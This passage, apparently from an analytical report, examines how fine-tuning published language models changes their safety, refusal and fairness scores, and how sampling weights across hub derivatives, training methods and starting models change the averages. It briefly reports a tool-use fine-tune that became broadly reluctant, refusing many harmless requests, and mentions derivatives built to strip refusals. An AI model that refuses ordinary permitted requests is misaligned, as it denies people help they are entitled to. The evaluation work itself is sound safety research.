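| APIGen-FC | Calling software functions | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | General instructions | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| **Average** | | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |

The average loss of 4.9 safety points depends heavily on which models are included. The pretrained model has the largest loss, but it isn't a fine-tune of the instruction-tuned version. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points. Also excluding Aegis-SFT-DPO and the model with its refusals removed lowers the average to 1.1 points.

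Aegis-SFT-DPO is worth leaving out both because its data is safety-related and because it probably wasn't fine-tuned from the instruction-tuned version. Han and Takahashi measured how far each model's parameters in one layer were from those of the instruction-tuned version. The distance was 18.3% for the pretrained model, Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct, but between 0.9% and 3.8% for the other five. The developers of Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct probably started from the pretrained model and changed it only slightly, although Han and Takahashi don't draw this conclusion.

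If that is right, both comparisons use the wrong parent. Compared with the pretrained model, Aegis-SFT-DPO gained 3.3 safety points and code-instruct gained 14.4. Using that parent for both would change the average for the seven actual fine-tunes from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 1.9. I would rather drop the two models than credit them with these gains, because their starting model was never aligned. Dropping code-instruct too leaves four models with an average loss of 0.6 points.

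None of these small averages differs reliably from zero. For the five models that lose 1.1 points on average, the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 6.6 points to a gain of 4.4. Each model's safety score also has a neutral band of up to about 4 points either way, because the test requests are chosen at random. By that standard, one of the five models is harmful, one is beneficial and three are neutral.

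The scoring adds more uncertainty. Three AI judges voted on each reply, and when Han and Takahashi checked replies from patched versions of their models, all three agreed only about 22% of the time. Every model also received a system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests. A model built to stop refusing lost only 1.9 points, which raises doubts about how well the safety score detects lost refusals in such small models.

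By contrast, the four fine-tunes in the Qwen3-1.7B family had safety effects of −13.5, −2.7, +0.5 and +18.5 points, averaging +0.7, but all four answered fewer harmless requests, by 20.1 points on average. The one that gained 18.5 safety points, a tool-use model whose card mentions refusal penalties, also lost 29.7 points on harmless requests. It seems to have become more reluctant to answer requests in general, so the sign of its alignment effect depends on how the score weights each kind of error.

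The audit's 20 derivatives include two further families of larger models, and at least six of the 20 were deliberate attempts to remove safety behaviour or were trained on harmful data. But a derivative's purpose was a poor predictor of its score. The Qwen model trained on harmful data lost 2.7 safety points, while one trained on programming problems lost 13.5. Safety notes on the model cards were also poor predictors. Aegis-SFT-DPO had one and scored badly, while Vikhr-Instruct had none and scored best of the Llama fine-tunes.

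The audit also found that, in the two small families, the parameter changes lined up with the model's refusal direction (a direction in its internal activations associated with refusing) about as little as random changes would. So the parameter changes don't seem to share trends like those Laufer and colleagues found in metadata, at least along this direction. Fine-tuning can still weaken refusals in other ways, and earlier experiments found that a change perpendicular to an alignment-related direction can still be unsafe.

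### Medical models

Restricting a sample of published models to a single subject can make it more uniform. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested 72 models as controllers of a simulated hospital robot. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or pushing a patient out of bed, and an AI judge decided whether each response violated the American Medical Association's principles of ethics. They also compared the 14 medical models in the sample with general-purpose counterparts.

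Seven of the 14 medical models committed fewer violations than their counterparts. The medical models' average violation rate was 3.4 points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.451). This doesn't show that medical fine-tuning has no effect, because if the pairs were independent draws, seven out of 14 would be compatible with anywhere from 23% to 77% of medical fine-tunes reducing violations.

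The pairs aren't independent, because they come from only six projects. In three of them, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, the medical models were less safe than their counterparts. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer. MedGemma was less safe in its 4-billion-parameter version and safer in its 27-billion-parameter version. Counting by project makes medical fine-tuning look somewhat worse than counting by model.

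A ceiling effect is unlikely to have hidden many gains on this test, because many of the starting models had plenty of room to improve. All of the Llama models in the study violated the principles in more than 60% of cases, and five of the six medical projects include models based on Llama.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JMedEthicBench*, found that the medical fine-tune scored lower on safety than the original model in both pairs they compared directly. They tested the models with three-turn conversations in Japanese that gradually push a model towards unethical medical help, and scored the replies from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). Qwen3-8B scored 5.60 and its medical fine-tune, II-Medical-8B, scored 4.50. For the 32-billion-parameter versions, the scores were 6.40 and 4.85.

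These two results don't contradict the even split among the 14 pairs. Both II-Medical models come from the same project, and even if they were independent and medical fine-tuning were as likely to help as to harm, both would get worse one time in four. The tests also differ, and a model that learns to reject a dangerous instruction to a robot might still comply after three turns of persuasion. We would need to run the same pairs on both tests to tell whether the models or the tests explain the difference.

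Medical training also lowered refusals by 24 and 16 points in the two SafeTune experiments described earlier. Both experiments used one fixed recipe, and their results were published regardless of the scores. Developers of medical models may mix in general instructions or reject versions that behave badly, so published medical models needn't resemble fresh fine-tunes on medical data.

### What the hub leaves out and what it repeats

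A sample of published derivatives misses private fine-tunes. A law firm that trains a model on its clients' contracts will probably keep it on its own servers, and a model fine-tuned through a commercial service usually stays with the provider. Hobbyists, researchers and companies that release their models are therefore likely to be overrepresented. No one seems to have measured how many private fine-tunes exist or how their alignment differs from that of published ones.

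**Failures.** People don't usually publish a model that came out broken, just as a lethal mutation never founds a bacterial colony. Suppose a share h of all finished fine-tunes is harmful, and people upload harmful ones with probability a and the rest with probability b. The harmful share on the hub is

ha / (ha + (1 − h)b)

If half of all fine-tunes are harmful and people upload 10% of those but 20% of the others, only a third of the published ones will be harmful. Most uploaders probably never run a safety test, though, so harm may make an upload less likely mainly when it comes with something they notice, such as gibberish. In contrast, someone who sets out to remove refusals will publish the model because it worked, which raises the harmful share. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

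One training run can produce many entries, as with the 11 checkpoints in Yoshida and colleagues' sample, and quantised copies add more. In January 2026, Han and Takahashi counted 845 fine-tunes, 617 adapters, 25 merges and 230 quantised copies of Llama-3.2-1B, so quantised copies made up 13% of the list. If half of the other derivatives were harmful and all the quantised copies were neutral, including the copies would lower the harmful share from 50% to 43%.

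**Incomplete records.** Laufer and colleagues could link models only where the uploader had declared a parent, and 67% of all models had a model card. Where both parent and child had cards, the child's was about half as long. In the audit's four small families, 1,298 derivatives passed the keyword filter. Of these, 362 had cards that clearly identified the training dataset, and only 65 documented the task, the method, the dataset and anything about safety.

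So neither an intent-based nor a content-based definition of benign data can be applied to most published models. Restricting the sample to well-documented models would make classification easier, but it would favour careful developers, who may also be more careful about safety. The restriction may also become harder to apply over time. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found that models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

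### Counting by repository, family or download

The simplest option is to give each repository (a single entry on the hub) the same sampling weight, but this gives a lot of weight to models that hardly anyone uses. Longpre and colleagues studied the hub's download history using the company's internal records. They counted each user at most once a day and removed models with fewer than 200 downloads. The 851,000 models that remained, out of 1.88 million, accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. A uniform draw from the full list would therefore pick one of the removed models about 55% of the time.

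Counting by family gives each starting model, or each project, the same total weight, however many derivatives it has. This stops one prolific account or one popular starting model from dominating the result. But a starting model with three derivatives then counts as much as one with three thousand. Counting by family also requires reliable records of which model each derivative came from, and the two probable mistakes among the eight Llama models suggest that even a careful audit can get the parent wrong.

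Download counts come closest to measuring what people use, but they need substantial cleaning. Some old models have huge counts because software downloads them automatically during routine tests. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted only downloads within a year of a model's release. Researchers also have to decide whether to count a derivative's downloads towards the derivative or the original model. Longpre and colleagues used both methods, for different analyses.

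Compressed versions matter more under this method. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, adapt or repackage other developers' models. Among models released between August 2024 and August 2025, the ten most downloaded included compressed copies of a small Llama model and a small Qwen model. Removing such copies as duplicates is sensible when counting repositories, but here it would remove versions that people run.

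The audit's safety effects give a rough idea of how much the unit can matter. Excluding the pretrained model, the Llama derivatives lost 3.1 points on average and the Qwen derivatives gained 0.7. We can weight the families equally, by the number of fine-tunes and adapters that Han and Takahashi collected for each (1,253 and 562), or by downloads of the pretrained models (1.68 million and 0.22 million):

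| Counting unit | Sampling weight of Llama | Sampling weight of Qwen | Mean safety effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 50% | 50% | −1.2 |
| Repository | 69% | 31% | −1.9 |
| Download | 89% | 11% | −2.7 |

The mean loss more than doubles between the first row and the last. The calculation assumes that a few hand-picked models can represent a whole family, and its result is fragile. Without the one Qwen model that gained 18.5 points, the Qwen average becomes a loss of 5.2, and counting by download gives the smallest loss instead of the largest.

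The right unit depends on the purpose. The mutation term in the Price equation counts every descendant once, which favours counting repositories after removing accidental duplicates. Downloads are a better unit for studying the models that people encounter, although a single download may serve one hobbyist or a million users.

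## How sampling weights change the answer in one study

The audit of Llama and Qwen derivatives was too small to support much reweighting, so the analysis of 235 models mentioned earlier is a better test. The researchers trained every model themselves, using a regular grid of starting models and methods, and counted how often people on Hugging Face use each method. We can therefore weight the measured alignment effects by those counts and see how the average changes.

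### A grid of 264 fine-tunes

The grid has four instruction-tuned starting models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B) and four training methods. LoRA and IA³ are adapters; IA³ learns factors that scale some of the model's internal activations. Prompt tuning and P-tuning are prompt-based methods that add vectors to the input. Prompt tuning adjusts these vectors directly, while P-tuning produces them with a small extra network.

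The researchers trained each pair of model and method under up to six settings, which varied in dataset, learning rate (0.00002 or 0.001) and number of epochs (one or five). Four settings used ordinary training on example answers. The other two used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. DPO didn't work with Gemma for technical reasons, so Gemma had only four settings. Training each of the 88 combinations three times gave 264 fine-tunes.

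Both datasets are cleaned, machine-written conversations, and each supplied about 20,800 training examples. UltraChat contains dialogues generated with ChatGPT. UltraFeedback contains answers that several models wrote and GPT-4 scored for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty.

The researchers then removed 29 models, leaving 235. Ten produced invalid output probabilities, and 19 had become so much worse at conversation that they were statistical outliers.

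The study measured safety by sending each model 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories, and using Llama Guard 2 to classify the replies as safe or unsafe. Before fine-tuning, the share of replies classified as safe was 93.9% for Llama, 92.1% for Gemma, 83.9% for Qwen and 55.2% for Mistral.

### A small average made of large differences

Across the 235 models, safety fell by an average of 2.58 points, which was not statistically significant, but results differed a lot by method. IA³ significantly raised safety. LoRA also tended to raise it, but its p-value of 0.059 was just above the study's threshold of 0.05, so the researchers slightly overstate the result when they call both gains significant. Prompt tuning and P-tuning significantly lowered safety, and P-tuning had the most variable results.

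The effect also depended on the starting model. Gemma became significantly less safe overall and in all 11 categories, Qwen improved slightly, and Llama hardly changed. Mistral's scores varied most, with a standard deviation of 14.8 points, compared with 5.8 for Qwen. Adapters made Mistral considerably safer, while P-tuning lowered its median score by up to 20 points. Mistral's developer states that the model has no built-in moderation, so it had little safety training to lose and a lot of room to improve.

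Ceiling effects explain only some of this pattern. The categories for child abuse and adult content started with average scores of 98% and 92%, and fell by 4.9 and 6.2 points. Malware started at 68% and rose by 1.9 points, but fraud also started at 68% and had the largest drop, 7.4 points. Across the 11 categories, the researchers found no significant correlation between the starting score and the change.

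They also found no significant difference in safety between the two learning rates, although one is 50 times the other. This is surprising given the experiments in which higher learning rates did more damage. One possible reason is that the failed models they removed came mostly from runs with high learning rates or from particular combinations of method and dataset. Another is that the comparison pools four methods, and a rate that suits LoRA may barely train a prompt vector.

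That second possibility might also explain some of the harm from prompt-based methods. A LoRA adapter usually doesn't change the model until training begins, but the prompt vectors in these experiments started with random values, which were placed in front of every request. If training then moved the vectors only slightly, part of the measured harm would come from this initial disturbance rather than from the dataset. Among the prompt-based models, the less safe ones also tended to be worse at conversation, as one would expect if the vectors disrupted the models generally. Among the adapters, by contrast, the safer ones tended to be worse at conversation.

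The researchers suggest instead that prompt-based methods redirect the model's processing around its safety training. Scoring the starting models with untrained vectors in front of each request would help distinguish between the two explanations.

### Fairness and programming

The fairness test, BBQ-Lite, has 15,876 multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Half the versions of each question are ambiguous. For example, a passage might mention that a boy and a girl spoke to their teacher after a maths class, and the question might be which of them is bad at maths. The right answer is that we don't know. The other versions include enough information to answer the question.

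Before fine-tuning, Qwen answered 95% of the ambiguous questions correctly, Mistral 66%, Llama 57% and Gemma 28%. Fine-tuning significantly lowered accuracy on these questions overall, and a quarter of the fine-tunes lost at least 13 points. Llama had been stable on safety, but a quarter of its fine-tunes lost 30 points or more here. Qwen's accuracy did not change significantly. Accuracy also fell on the questions with enough information, but by less.

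IA³ was the only method with no significant effect on any of the overall fairness measures. LoRA lowered accuracy on ambiguous questions, and the prompt-based methods lowered it on both ambiguous and unambiguous ones. A company that chose LoRA for its safety results could therefore still get a model that makes unsupported assumptions about people.

In an extension, the researchers trained 96 more models on CodeAlpaca, a dataset of programming tasks. The safety of these models differed significantly from that of the starting models, overall and in nine of the 11 categories. It did not differ significantly from that of matching models trained on UltraFeedback. This makes it less likely that the results are peculiar to conversational data, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of data have the same effect. The programming models did slightly better on fairness questions that included enough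 information to answer.

### Reweighting the methods

Before the removals, each method supplied exactly a quarter of the grid. But on the hub, the researchers counted 48,007 models made with LoRA, 640 with prompt tuning, 448 with P-tuning and 100 with IA³, so LoRA accounts for almost 98% of the total.

A set of follow-up experiments on UltraFeedback provides an average effect for each method, over all four starting models and three repeats. The table uses LoRA at rank 4, as in the main grid, and 20 vectors for each prompt-based method. The last two columns are in percentage points:

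| Method | Share of grid | Share on hub | Safety | Accuracy on ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 25% | 97.6% | +4.9 | −5.9 |
| IA³ | 25% | 0.2% | +0.9 | −8.5 |
| Prompt tuning | 25% | 1.3% | −6.3 | −9.4 |
| P-tuning | 25% | 0.9% | −15.3 | −21.6 |
| **Average with equal weights** | | | −3.9 | −11.4 |
| **Average with hub weights** | | | +4.6 | −6.1 |

Fine-tuning lowers safety by about 4 points with equal weights but raises it by between 4 and 5 points with hub weights. The models are the same in both cases. The result changes because the hub-weighted average is close to the effect of LoRA alone.

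Accuracy on ambiguous questions would fall under any weighting, because all four methods lowered it.

We can also ask how common LoRA has to be before the safety average becomes positive. If p is LoRA's share and the other three methods split the rest equally, their average effect is −6.9, and the overall average is

4.9p − 6.9(1 − p)

This is positive when p is above about 58%. The hub share is far above that level, so even large errors in the counts wouldn't change the sign.

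The methods' settings change the average more under equal weights than under hub weights. With 50 vectors instead of 20, P-tuning's effect was +2.3 points rather than −15.3. With 100 vectors, prompt tuning's loss grew to 13.2 points. Across all listed settings for the four methods, the average ranges from −5.6 to +1.1 points with equal weights and from +4.5 to +6.9 with hub weights. None of these differences between settings was statistically significant for safety, so they may be partly noise.

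As a check, the researchers also had GPT-4.1 judge replies from all four methods. Switching from equal weights to hub weights lowers the average share of unsafe replies from 24.5% to 16.1% with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and from 23.6% to 14.2% with Llama Guard 2, a similar drop. The check covers only fine-tuned models, so it can't confirm that the hub-weighted average is better than the starting models' score.

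Reweighting also uses the data less efficiently. The calculation draws on 12 models per method, 48 in all, but almost all the weight falls on 12 of them. A standard formula for the equivalent number of equally weighted models is

12 / (0.976² + 0.013² + 0.009² + 0.002²) ≈ 12.6

Even these 12 runs aren't independent draws, because they come from four starting models and one dataset. Someone who wants to know about fine-tuning on the hub would learn more from another 36 LoRA runs on different data than from the 36 runs with the other methods.

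### Reweighting the starting models

The hub-weighted average still gives each of the four starting models a 25% share. The researchers' hub counts suggest about 45% for Qwen, 23% for Llama, 19% for Gemma and 13% for Mistral, so Mistral's share should be about half as large.

This could matter a good deal, because LoRA's average gain of 4.9 points adds up to 19.7 points over the four models. In the main grid, Llama, Qwen and Gemma stayed roughly level under LoRA while Mistral gained substantially. Suppose, as a simplification, that the whole gain came from Mistral. At Mistral's hub share, the average gain from LoRA would be

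0.13 × 19.7 ≈ 2.6 points

If we required every starting model to be properly aligned, we would probably exclude Mistral, and the gain would disappear. The positive average may mostly reflect one weakly aligned model learning to refuse from other models' answers.

A proper calculation would need the number of hub models for each pair of starting model and method. Multiplying the two sets of shares assumes that Mistral users choose LoRA as often as Qwen users do. Because LoRA is so dominant, the resulting error is probably small, but it could be large in an ensemble where the methods are more evenly spread.

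### Strata with no measurements

No set of weights can correct for a kind of fine-tune that the experiment didn't include. The most obvious omission here is full fine-tuning. LoRA's 98% is a share of four parameter-efficient methods, not of everything on the hub. For Llama-3.2-1B, Han and Takahashi counted 845 fine-tunes and 617 adapters. If we treat all 845 as full fine-tunes, they make up 58% of that total, and the overall average is

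0.58x + 0.42 × 4.6

where x is the unknown effect of full fine-tuning. The average is negative if full fine-tuning costs more than about 3.4 points of safety, which seems quite possible given the losses in earlier experiments. The 58% is only a rough guide, since people can merge a LoRA adapter into a model and upload the result as an ordinary fine-tune.

The data are just as limited. The researchers looked for the datasets most used for fine-tuning on Hugging Face, but two of the most common, tweet_eval and ag_news, are for classifying text. They chose two popular conversational datasets instead, which makes sense for testing chat models but isn't a representative sample of what people train on. Both datasets had been filtered for quality and had already been used to train another chat model, Zephyr.

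The SafeTune experiments show why this is a problem. They also used LoRA, yet 15 of their 16 fine-tunes refused less than their starting models. The starting models and tests were different, but the data is the most likely explanation for much of the gap. Dolly's human-written answers may teach a model to answer anything, while UltraFeedback's highly rated answers probably include some careful refusals. Knowing that nearly everyone uses LoRA doesn't tell us how often they use data like Dolly.

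### Matching the ensemble to the question

Both averages are mostly irrelevant to a company about to fine-tune one model. A hospital that has settled on Llama and LoRA should look at the results for that combination, and preferably fine-tune on its own data with several seeds. Based on the grid, it could expect little change in safety but should worry about fairness. P-tuning's popularity on the hub is irrelevant to its decision.

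An auditor of the hub needs to know what people publish, and that changes quickly. The researchers' crawl covered 834,963 models. Hugging Face (2026) reports in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* that the site had more than 2 million public models in 2025. Constellation Research quotes a later count from Hugging Face's open-model report, in which Qwen had 151,448 derivatives, 4.7 times as many as Llama. In the earlier counts, Qwen's share was about twice Llama's. The two counts may include different kinds of derivative, but an audit that kept the old weights would probably overweight Llama.

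The same report puts Qwen's growth at roughly 180 to 210 new repositories a day during the first seven months of 2026, or about 40,000 in total. It also lists 82,506 derivatives for Google, but that number can't be used directly as Gemma's share because Google has published many other models.

Filters also change the sampling weights. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* counts only derivatives with more than five downloads, as a sign that the fine-tune is meaningful. An auditor can sensibly apply this rule to study only models that somebody has used, but should then exclude the models it removes when measuring alignment too.

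Someone might instead want to know whether fine-tuning in general tends to harm alignment, including in models that are later discarded. Published models are a poor sample because of the selection biases described earlier. The grid is better in one respect, since the researchers reported on every run except the broken ones. But they chose which combinations to run, so the results still need weights from outside the study.

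### How the Price equation counts parents

To answer evolutionary questions, we need a record of which model each fine-tune came from. According to *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics*, the Price equation applies to any kind of transmission, including learning and culture, so we can use it for AI models. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* calls our mutation term the transmission term.

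There are two common ways to divide the total. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* uses the same transmission term as the equation given earlier, E(w · Δz) / w̄, which multiplies each parent's change by that parent's relative number of offspring.

*A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* uses a version in which every parent counts once:

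change in average z = Cov(w, z′) / w̄ + E(Δz)

Here z′ is the average score of a parent's offspring, which replaces the parent's own score z in the selection term. The second version moves the link between popularity and change out of the transmission term and into the selection term, because

E(w · Δz) / w̄ = E(Δz) + Cov(w, Δz) / w̄

In an invented example, starting model A scores 90 and has 90 fine-tunes, which lose 5 points on average. Starting model B scores 80 and has 10 fine-tunes, which gain 3 points on average. The two starting models average 85 and the 100 fine-tunes average 84.8, so the total change is −0.2.

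| How the transmission term counts parents | Selection | Transmission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By number of fine-tunes | +4.0 | −4.2 | −0.2 |
| Once each | +0.8 | −1.0 | −0.2 |

Both versions are correct, but mixing them gives a wrong answer. If a researcher measured selection from the parents' scores (+4.0) and then added the plain average effect per starting model (−1.0), the population would seem to have gained 3 points when it had lost a little. This mistake is easy to make with a grid like the one above, in which three of the four starting models have the same number of fine-tunes. To use the grid's results in the first version, a researcher has to weight each starting model by its actual number of descendants.

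The equation also lets some parents count for more from the start. *Price's equation made clear* assigns each parent a relative abundance, which is usually equal for all individuals but can be larger for some, for example because they are physically bigger. For AI models, the abundance could be the number of running copies. We would then need to count descendants in running copies too, or the parent and descendant averages would describe different populations.

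*Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* counts a surviving individual among its own offspring. A starting model normally stays on the hub after people fine-tune it, so under this rule it would count as one of its own descendants, with zero change. Including it barely affects the average change for model A, which has 90 other descendants, but halves the average for a model with a single fine-tune.

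Neither version of the transmission term measures mutation before selection, because both use the descendants that made it into the population. Suppose a developer trains ten fine-tunes whose effects average −2 points, with a standard deviation of 4, and publishes only the safest. The best of ten normally distributed values is about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the published model's expected effect is

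−2 + 1.54 × 4 ≈ +4.2 points

If the population consists of published models, we should enter +4.2 as the change for this parent. To model training first and the developer's choice afterwards, we should enter −2 instead, which we can find only by also measuring the nine discarded models. Using +4.2 and then adding a separate term for the developer's choice would count that selection twice.

Forecasts need one further correction, because the ordinary Price equation treats each parent's number of offspring and their scores as known. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* treats them as random, which adds a term for how the two vary together within a single parent. For instance, if a new model's first fine-tunes turn out well by chance, more people may build on it. The model would then have both good results and many fine-tunes, even if it were no better suited to fine-tuning than its rivals.

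### What a study should report

Readers can't apply different weights to a single average, because it doesn't give the effect in each stratum. The most useful thing to publish is therefore a table of effects by starting model, method and type of data, with the number of separate training runs behind each entry. For each combination, the table should give the mean, the harmful and beneficial shares, and the neutral band. Separate averages for each model and each method aren't enough, because in the grid they wouldn't show that LoRA helped Mistral much more than it helped the other models.

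The researchers say how many models they filtered out and why, and acknowledge that the filter could hide some of the worst damage. It would also help to have the safety scores of the 19 models they excluded for poor conversation, to show how much the filter changes the overall effect. If those models had lost 30 points on average, including them would change the effect from −2.6 to −4.6. If they had instead gained 10 points because the judge counted their garbled replies as safe, the effect would be −1.6. The ten models with invalid outputs have no meaningful score, so a study should list them separately as failures.

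A study should state which population its average is meant to describe and show how the average changes under other plausible weights. It should date its hub counts and describe what they include. If a stratum has no data, the study can still calculate how large an effect in that stratum would reverse the result, such as the 3.4-point loss for full fine-tuning. A break-even weight is also useful because readers who disagree with the hub counts can compare their own estimate of LoRA's share with 58%.
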